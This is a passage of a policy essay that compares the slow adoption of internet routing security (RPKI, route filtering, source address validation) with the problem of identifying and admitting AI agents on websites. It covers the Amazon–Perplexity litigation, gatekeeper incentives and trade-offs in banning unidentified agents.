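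Rejecting invalid routes, or filtering, carries more risk for the operator than signing does. Suppose a carrier's filter would stop one hijack a year but also block ten legitimate networks whose records contain mistakes. Customers who couldn't reach those networks would blame the carrier, while few would notice that it had prevented a hijack. APNIC lists the fear of dropping legitimate traffic among the main reasons operators put off filtering. Operators therefore tend to start with signing, although it achieves little without filtering.

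### Whether competition can drive adoption

In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg argued in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* that better security alone would not persuade enough operators to adopt path security, which would let networks check every step of a route as well as its origin. They said governments should use operators' interest in revenue instead.

Networks with path security are meant to prefer a secure route when two routes are otherwise equally good. Suppose providers X and Y each carry half of a company's traffic and earn $5,000 a month from it. If X adopts path security for $1,000 a month, it wins all the traffic and earns $9,000 after costs. Y then earns nothing until it adopts too. Once both have adopted, each earns $4,000, less than at the start, but neither can drop path security without losing its traffic to the other.

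Gill and colleagues tested this with theory and large simulations based on data about real networks. They found that a small group of early adopters, recruited by governments or industry groups, was enough to get most of the internet to adopt secure routing. The result depends on how operators choose routes. Bush (2011), a veteran network engineer, objected that the simulations assume providers prefer routes through their own customers, when some of the largest providers had preferred other routes for decades. Schapira (2011) replied on a mailing list for network operators that the plan works even if operators consider security only after cost and path length.

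Two of the three researchers later co-wrote *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013), which gives a reason for caution. The team surveyed 100 network operators about how they would choose routes. Under the most popular policies, partial use of path security added little to the protection that origin checks already provided.

Nobody has tried the full plan, and hardly any network uses the path security standard that the IETF published in 2017. RPKI has spread without the competition for traffic that Gill and colleagues had in mind. Signing protects an operator's existing traffic but attracts almost no new traffic. In IPinfo's measurements, a typical route with a valid record reaches 596 of the routers that supply public routing data, compared with 595 for a typical route with no record.

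### A precaution that mostly helps strangers

Signing protects the operator that signs, while checking for forged source addresses mostly protects others. Every packet of data carries the address of its sender, which an attacker can replace with a victim's. If the attacker sends small requests to public servers under the victim's address, the servers send their larger replies to the victim. If the replies are 50 times the size of the requests, an attacker sending 100 megabits a second can direct 5 gigabits a second at the victim.

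The attacker's own network could stop this with source address validation, which means dropping outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong to the network. The network has to do the checking, while most of the benefit goes to victims elsewhere. This is close to a weakest-link problem, since attackers can look for a network that doesn't check.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) measured how many networks let out packets with forged addresses. Volunteers installed a program that tries to send such packets to the researchers' servers. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let them out, 19 years after the IETF had recommended blocking them as best practice. The true share may be higher, because people who volunteer may tend to use better-run networks.

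The researchers also contacted operators whose networks had failed. They confirmed repairs in 352 small blocks of addresses but found about ten times as many that remained open. Some of those repairs might have happened anyway. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that compared several kinds of notification with no notification. None of them significantly increased the use of source address validation.

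Up to three quarters of the tested networks blocked forged packets, but the rest were enough for attackers to work from, and telling their operators about the problem did little. CAIDA's *SPOOFER*, a leaflet from the research centre that runs the tests, lists stronger remedies, including public shaming, safer default settings in equipment, liability, insurance and regulation.

### Whether members of a voluntary programme keep its rules

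Operators have also made public commitments through Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), an industry programme that started in November 2014. Its members promise to stop incorrect announcements from spreading, keep their contact details up to date, and register their addresses so that others can check announcements. According to a presentation by MANRS (2021), these three actions are compulsory for network operators, while a fourth, source address validation, is optional. Of the four actions, source address validation provides the least benefit to the operator taking it.

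*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) checked MANRS members' behaviour against public routing data. In May 2022, more than 95% met the registration requirement and more than 83% met the filtering requirement. The higher rate for registration fits members' incentives, because registration helps the member itself. Du's update, *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (2023), found that 85% met both in November 2022.

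Members also did better than other networks, but that doesn't show that joining changed them. Careful operators may be more likely to join, and members are a small minority of all networks. Filtering is also hard to verify from outside, as SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch domain registry, found when it built a prototype test for MANRS. A network that passes on no false routes may have a good filter, or it may have received none.

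China Telecom, which caused several major routing errors between 2010 and 2019, joined MANRS in late 2020. Kentik has seen no major leak from a Chinese carrier since. This is encouraging, but the company presumably joined because it had already decided to improve.

### How far signing and filtering have spread

The share of routes with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026, according to IPinfo. In each of the two previous years it had risen by less than four percentage points. Counting addresses instead of routes shows where the increase came from:

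| Area | Addresses in valid routes, September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| World outside China | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| China | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Egypt | 23% | 99% |
| Mexico | 37% | 78% |
| South Africa | 38% | 60% |

These figures cover IPv4, the older of the two kinds of internet address. Outside China, growth was slightly slower than the year before, so the sudden rise in the world figure came mostly from China.

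Much of that rise came through China's national registry, which increased its entries from 2,336 to 95,535 between 1 April and 20 July, mostly on behalf of a few large carriers. APNIC's *Strengthening regional cooperation for an open and interoperable Internet* reports that the three biggest had already told APNIC they planned to expand their use of RPKI. NNIX, a Chinese exchange where networks connect to one another, presents RPKI as part of its response to a new government document. All three carriers are state-owned, so official encouragement may have worked much like an order. China's progress is therefore weak evidence that independent operators will sign voluntarily.

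Filtering of invalid routes lags behind the adoption of valid records. In February 2026, 60.3% of routes had valid records, but only 26.6% of the places that APNIC tested rejected invalid routes. The share rejecting them was 61.3% in the region that covers the United States and Canada and 13.2% in Asia-Pacific. In Indonesia, the share of routes with valid records rose from 66% to more than 90% within three months in 2025, but filtering was only a little over 22% in spring 2026.

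Yet invalid routes do not spread far. In IPinfo's data, a typical invalid route reaches only two routers, while other routes typically reach about 600. Kentik says more cautiously that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. These figures differ from APNIC's 26.6% partly because the methods differ. APNIC tests whether users can still reach an address with an invalid route, which takes only one open path. IPinfo counts the routers that receive the route, and these belong to networks that volunteer their data and may be better run than average.

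The other reason is that when large carriers filter, they also protect the networks that connect through them. Suppose 100 small networks each buy their connection from one of four carriers, 25 from each. If three carriers filter, 75 small networks are protected, although only three of the 104 networks filter. By 2024, nearly all of the largest carriers were rejecting invalid routes, which cut the spread of those routes by half to two thirds, according to the Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, another global carrier, joined them in February 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has signed more than 99% of its addresses and rejects invalid routes throughout its main network.

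Simulations also suggest that the core matters most. *Ain't How You Deploy* (2024) compared defences at 19 central networks with wider deployment, running 1,000 simulations for each combination of attack, defence and deployment. Usually neither approach was clearly better, so the paper favours the 19 networks as simpler and cheaper. This result supports starting with the core but doesn't show that the other networks can ignore the problem.

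Free tools helped too. APNIC says established software made signing easy, and Cloudflare's public website *Is BGP Safe Yet?* shows which networks filter. There is less evidence that customer demand made much difference. A business can ask its provider to filter, but few customers know which routes their provider accepts.

### What governments have required

The United States came close to making large providers report their progress on routing security. On 6 June 2024, all five FCC commissioners voted for a proposal (FCC, 2024) that would require every broadband provider to write a plan for securing its routes with RPKI. The FCC's notice (2024) would also require nine of the largest providers to file data every quarter. Smaller providers would have to show their plans only on request, and large ones could stop filing detailed plans once they reached a certain level of security. The proposal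 did not require anyone to filter routes. It relied on companies acting because they had to report their progress.

The FCC has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. The last step listed is a public notice from September 2024, and the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (August 2026) classes the proposal as a long-term action with no next step determined. The White House published a roadmap for routing security in September 2024 and set up a working group. The FCC limited its role in that group because its own rules were pending, as Friedman (2024) reports in *FCC provides details on participation in routing security working group*.

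The FCC has since moved towards voluntary measures. In November 2025 it rescinded a separate, broader ruling on telecoms security (FCC, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025). The dissenting commissioner warned that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers (GRC Report, *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*). Commissioner Olivia Trusty, in the majority, said that the rescinded ruling risked confusion and that providers' voluntary steps had brought real progress. Both commissioners have a point on routing, since filtering spread among large carriers without a federal rule, but at least a quarter of tested networks still let forged packets out in 2019.

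Since 2024, the European Union has required cloud companies, data centres and some other digital services to apply best practices in routing security, but it has not specifically required RPKI.

### What this suggests for signed agent requests

Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard by which agents sign their web requests, depends on both signing and checking, as RPKI does. An agent's signature does little until websites check it, and websites gain little from checking until many agents sign. Experience with routing suggests that a few large companies could break this deadlock. For example, Cloudflare's decision to check signatures matters far more than any single site's.

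Websites can also reward signing, which networks don't do for one another. A website could let signed agents make 60 requests a minute and unsigned ones only five, giving developers a reason to sign even if nobody ever impersonated their agents. In routing, signed and unsigned routes travel equally far, so an operator who delays signing loses no traffic unless someone hijacks its addresses. The website's incentive is much closer to the competition that Gill and colleagues proposed.

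A valid routing record, like an agent's signature, is not evidence of good conduct, and a spammer can hold one. In the Chinese campaign, the origin was genuine, but another network falsely claimed to be directly connected to it. Chains of agents have the same weakness, since a genuine signature from one agent is little evidence about the others.

Signed requests also depend on routing, because sites fetch an agent's public key from a web address. An attacker could hijack that address and obtain a certificate for it, as happened to Softaculous. The attacker could then publish a different key and sign requests as the agent until someone noticed.

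Source address validation is the better guide to whether developers will restrain their own agents, because restraint, like validation, mostly benefits others. Many developers might restrain their agents anyway, just as many networks validate addresses, but the trial by Lone and colleagues suggests that reminders won't persuade the rest. Those developers would need a stronger reason, such as liability, a common rule or being refused access.

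### Why agents are a harder case

There are far fewer networks than agents, and they change more slowly. A new network needs a registered number, addresses and at least one neighbour willing to connect it, while a deployer can create a new agent by copying an existing one. MANRS can check its members one by one, but a similar programme for agents would have to check deployers or developers rather than individual agents.

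RPKI also started with a great advantage, because five regional registries already recorded who held which addresses. They could vouch for a holder without deciding who deserved the addresses. No such record exists for agents, whose owners can easily change domain names.

An invalid route is usually easy to define too. The holder of an address block either has or hasn't authorised a network to announce it, and every carrier can reach the same answer. But whether an agent should visit a website depends on the site, the task and the number of requests. One shop may welcome an agent that another has good reason to refuse, so no carrier could make that decision for both.

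Finally, when a carrier drops a false route, every network that depends on the carrier benefits. Carriers can't check agents' signatures for websites in the same way, because web requests are normally encrypted. Only the site, or a company that handles its traffic, can check the signature, and the company's checks protect only the sites that use it.

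## Who controls access, and which agents escape it

Signed requests give power to whoever decides which signatures to accept. That may be a website, a network company such as Cloudflare, or the company that supplies an agent's model, and any of them may gain by turning away a rival's agent. The agents that do the most harm may never sign their requests. Critics of access controls therefore fear that a few companies will decide which honest agents can work, without keeping dishonest ones out.

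### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over admitting agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital rights group filed in the case, and the court's own account describe how it works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
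2. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, fetches the page from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which link to click, and the assistant follows them in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and Amazon has trouble telling the assistant from a person. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyers, accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to the letter, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the assistant. Perplexity refused and Amazon blocked the assistant, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

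Amazon argues that an app which buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect whether those businesses choose to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Its lawyers added that attackers can hijack Perplexity's Comet and that the assistant may miss the best price or delivery option. Perplexity replied that Amazon cares more about showing people ads and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In court, it also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Blocking Comet would help both Amazon's security and its advertising business, so the block alone is poor evidence of Amazon's motive.

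In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that users had given Perplexity permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon hadn't. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out that order. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user is the one accessing Amazon because the assistant is only a tool. At the hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user might instead be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

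The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could criminalize people for using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and needlessly hold back a new technology.

The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites an earlier case that shows how much such terms can matter. The data company hiQ won an appeal over whether copying LinkedIn's public pages was hacking, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

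Amazon is now similarly turning to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how Comet's parts communicate.

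That same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' log-in details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Unlike Comet, Muse runs its browser on a cloud server. Ropes & Gray warn that the hacking law might still apply when a developer's system contacts a site directly. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents on users' computers, where they are hardest for sites to recognise.

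### When a gatekeeper gains by refusing

Perplexity's complaint about advertising is easier to judge with numbers. If a hypothetical shop earns $3 from the goods in an average order and $2 from ads shown to the customer, it earns only $3 when an outside agent places the order and skips the ads. If the shop blocks the agent and 70% of the agent's users return to order for themselves, it earns an average of $3.50 for each order the agent would have placed. Blocking is then profitable even if the agent puts no load on the servers and poses no security risk. A small shop that kept only 20% of those customers would earn an average of just $1. Shops are therefore more likely to gain from refusing agents when their customers have few good alternatives.

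Amazon also has its own agents. Its Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. CNBC reported in January 2026 that some retailers had found their products on Amazon without their agreement. They can opt out, but this respects their decisions less than Amazon asks Perplexity to respect its own. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. But Customer Experience Dive quotes Amazon as saying it expects to find ways to work with outside agents once they offer a better customer experience.

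Cloudflare's list of approved agents raises a similar concern, even though Cloudflare doesn't run a shop, because of the minimum traffic requirement that Agent Community criticises. Mistakes also have different effects when one company decides for many sites. If a thousand sites each review agents separately and wrongly refuse 2% of honest ones, an honest agent loses access to about 20 sites. If they all rely on one reviewer with the same error rate, 2% of honest agents lose access to all thousand sites and the rest lose none. Cloudflare's customers can override its decisions, but a site owner who never hears of a new agent has no reason to do so.

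Model companies could become gatekeepers too. The three companies whose models most agents use also sell their own agents. Anyone building a shopping agent on OpenAI's models, for example, competes with OpenAI's own agent and needs OpenAI's permission to operate. Such developers can instead use freely downloadable models, but attackers can also use these to avoid a model company's control.

### What could keep gatekeepers in check

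Open standards such as Web Bot Auth let a site check who sent a request without hiring any particular company. Companies can therefore compete to provide this checking, but each site alone still decides whether to admit an agent.

Portable credentials would help newcomers more. A shop could sign a statement that an agent had made a million requests without trouble, and the agent could show it to other shops. Cloudflare would have less influence over which agents get access, because a good record elsewhere could substitute for a place on its list. But some shop would still have to admit the agent first, and a developer with a good record could sell the record to someone who plans to abuse it.

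Lawmakers could go further and forbid large platforms to treat rivals' agents worse than their own. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. A similar duty for agents might require Amazon to apply the same request limits and identification rules to Muse as to its own assistant. Fees for access would complicate such a duty. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists two open questions, how money will change hands and whether the big platforms will agree on rules at all. In the example of the shop, a fee of $2 an order would replace the lost advertising income. Even if the shop charged every agent the same $2, it would be paying itself for its own agent's orders, so only rivals would bear the cost.

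Operators reply that they need to be able to refuse an agent quickly, without first proving to a regulator that it is dangerous. Eric Goldman, a law professor, partly agrees in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He writes that operators need a right of refusal to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more of any legal right than they need. If every site could attach serious legal penalties to its terms, ordinary people would have to check that they had permission before visiting each one.

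Some visits are valuable because the operator would rather prevent them. EFF cite ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm. An operator with an unlimited right of refusal could turn away journalists who use agents for such work.

A reasonable compromise would let any operator immediately block an agent for its conduct, such as making too many requests or hiding its identity, and require only the largest companies to give reasons and hear appeals. Amazon could then block Comet for posing as Chrome, but it would have to give reasons for blocking Comet if the agent had identified itself and stayed within the limits. A volunteer archive would not have to give reasons in either case. This rule would do little for developers if appeals took months, because a start-up may run out of money before it wins.

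### Agents that remain outside

Rules for gatekeepers assume that agents come to the gate. Four kinds of agent can avoid at least some of the tools:

| Agent | Access conditions | Identification | Liability | Common limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a user's own computer | Account limits work, but blocking agents alone is hard | Only if it volunteers | The user may be easier to sue than the developer | Hard to apply unless the developer builds them in |
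| Uses a freely downloadable model | Work as for other agents | Only if the deployer chooses | Works if the victim can find the deployer | No model company can enforce them |
| Comes from a developer abroad | Work as for other agents | Works if it signs | Courts may be unable to collect | Need the other country's help |
| Hides what it is | Work only if they apply to people too | Fails | Fails until someone traces it | Fail unless an operator can detect the agent |

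An agent on a user's computer shares the user's internet address, browser and log-in. An online shop can still limit what the account does because it knows the account holder. A public website without log-ins has only the address, which may belong to a whole household or office.

A court could order Perplexity to change the instructions its servers send to Comet's assistant, which depends on them. If the same assistant ran on a downloadable model on the user's own machine, no company could see its work or stop it. The user could also remove any restraints the developer had trained into the model. The site would still receive the assistant's requests, so a rate limit would work as well as it does for any other agent.

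Technical and legal tools also differ in how well they reach agents from abroad. A registry can limit a foreign deployer's requests without involving any government. A court can order the deployer to pay for an outage, but collecting the money may be impossible if the deployer has no property in the country. Server and payment companies could refuse such deployers, as ports refuse vessels that break fishing rules.

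Agents that hide are the hardest to control, and hiding may not cost much. An attacker could run a cheap open model, or buy access to a commercial one from someone who resells it illegally. Resale makes it harder for even the model company to identify the attacker, because the account is in the name of the reseller or of someone whose account was stolen. The company can still close that account once it notices the abuse, but it can't cut off an attacker who runs an open model.

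A service can reduce the harm such agents do without knowing who sent them. Once a registry fixes a security flaw, for example, no agent can use it to break in. This is a good reason to improve services instead of trying to identify every agent, but it applies mainly to break-ins. A well-secured server can still receive more requests than it can handle, and a volunteer project may not have time to follow good practice.

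### Refusing unknown agents or limiting the harm they can do

A service could refuse every agent that doesn't identify itself. This is easy to do and gives developers a reason to identify their agents. But it would turn away newcomers with no record and people who have good reasons for privacy, and some attackers would still get in with a stolen or newly bought identity.

Whether a ban is worth this cost depends on what the service does. Out of 10,000 visits by unidentified agents, say that 100 are harmful and that half of the attackers behind them would get around a ban. The ban then prevents 50 harmful visits and 9,900 harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a harmful visit costs more than 198 times what a harmless one is worth. The following values are invented, but they show how far the answer can vary within a single service:

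| Action by an unidentified agent | Value if harmless | Cost if harmful | Cost divided by value | Ban worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | $0.01 | $0.05 | 5 | No |
| Downloading a package | $0.10 | $0.10 | 1 | No |
| Publishing a package | $5 | $100,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Making a payment of any size | $2 | $1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| Making a payment of up to $100 | $2 | $100 | 50 | No |

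A ban would do less harm than this and make sense more often if many honest deployers responded by identifying their agents, but it would make sense less often if most attackers evaded it.

A public information page, such as a government's list of clinics, should usually stay open to agents. An agent that reads it can do little damage except by overloading the server, and the operator can reduce that risk by serving stored copies and slowing down any address that sends too many requests. Someone looking up a clinic may also have a strong reason not to identify themselves. A ban on agents would be hard to enforce fairly, since the operator would have to guess which visitors were agents.

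A package registry needs different rules for downloading and publishing. Its operator can let anyone download packages within a rate limit, but should know who is responsible for each publisher, because a single malicious package may reach thousands of organisations. The operator can also hold new packages for a day while automated scanners check them. If a malicious package would be installed 1,000 times an hour and a scanner takes six hours to find it, the hold prevents 6,000 installations. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so the operator would need a faster route for trusted publishers.

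Better checks can make a ban unnecessary. If the day's delay stopped 99% of malicious packages, the average cost of a harmful submission in the table would fall from $100,000 to $1,000. That is 200 times the value of a harmless one, barely enough to justify a ban. But attackers can test their packages against public scanners before submitting them, so a registry should not assume it will catch 99%.

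A payment system has the strongest case for refusing unknown agents, but it mainly needs to know whose money is moving and whether that person agreed. The name of the agent's software matters less. The system could accept small payments from any agent with a valid account and ask the account holder to confirm larger ones. If a thief took over the agent, the limit on unconfirmed payments would cap the loss. Someone who wanted privacy from the shop could still use an account that only the payment company could trace. A newcomer's agent could start work without anyone's approval.

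The two answers therefore work best together, with the service improving its defences and then requiring identification for the actions that are still dangerous. But each operator would have to pay for its own improvements, while much of the burden of a ban falls on the agents it excludes, so operators may choose bans even where better defences would do more good. Public funding for the security of volunteer-run registries would help them afford better defences.

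### What data would settle the dispute

Fears about gatekeepers would be easier to assess if operators published how often they refuse each type of agent. Those rates alone would not be enough, because some types may behave worse than others. Researchers could also send agents to the same sites with identical tasks and request rates, varying only the name on the signature. If sites refused 5% of visits under a large company's name and 30% under a newcomer's, the disadvantage of being unknown would be 25 percentage points. On a platform with its own agent, researchers could also compare that agent's access with a rival's.

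The case for identification depends on how much harm unidentified agents cause relative to their traffic. If they made 20% of agent requests and caused 80% of the damage, their average request would be 16 times as harmful as an identified agent's, which might justify a stricter policy. If they caused only 20% of the damage, knowing whether an agent was identified would do little to predict its risk.

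The shares of damage caused by identified and unidentified agents are hard to measure, because agents that pass for people are not counted as agents and those with a signature are easier to blame. Researchers should start from the damage, taking a random sample of outages, fraudulent payments and malicious packages and tracing each one to its source. Some cases will remain unsolved, so researchers should report a range rather than a single figure. If investigators traced 60% of the damage to identified agents and 10% to unidentified ones, and could not explain the other 30%, the unidentified share could be from 10% to 40%.

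Even a high share would not prove that a ban works, since the same attackers might return under new names. A group of registries could test this by requiring publishers to identify themselves at some registries first, in random order, and adding scanning and delays at others. If malicious packages fell at the registries that required identification but rose by as much elsewhere, the requirement would only have moved the attacks. The registries would also need to count the honest publishers who gave up, or they would record every departure as a success.
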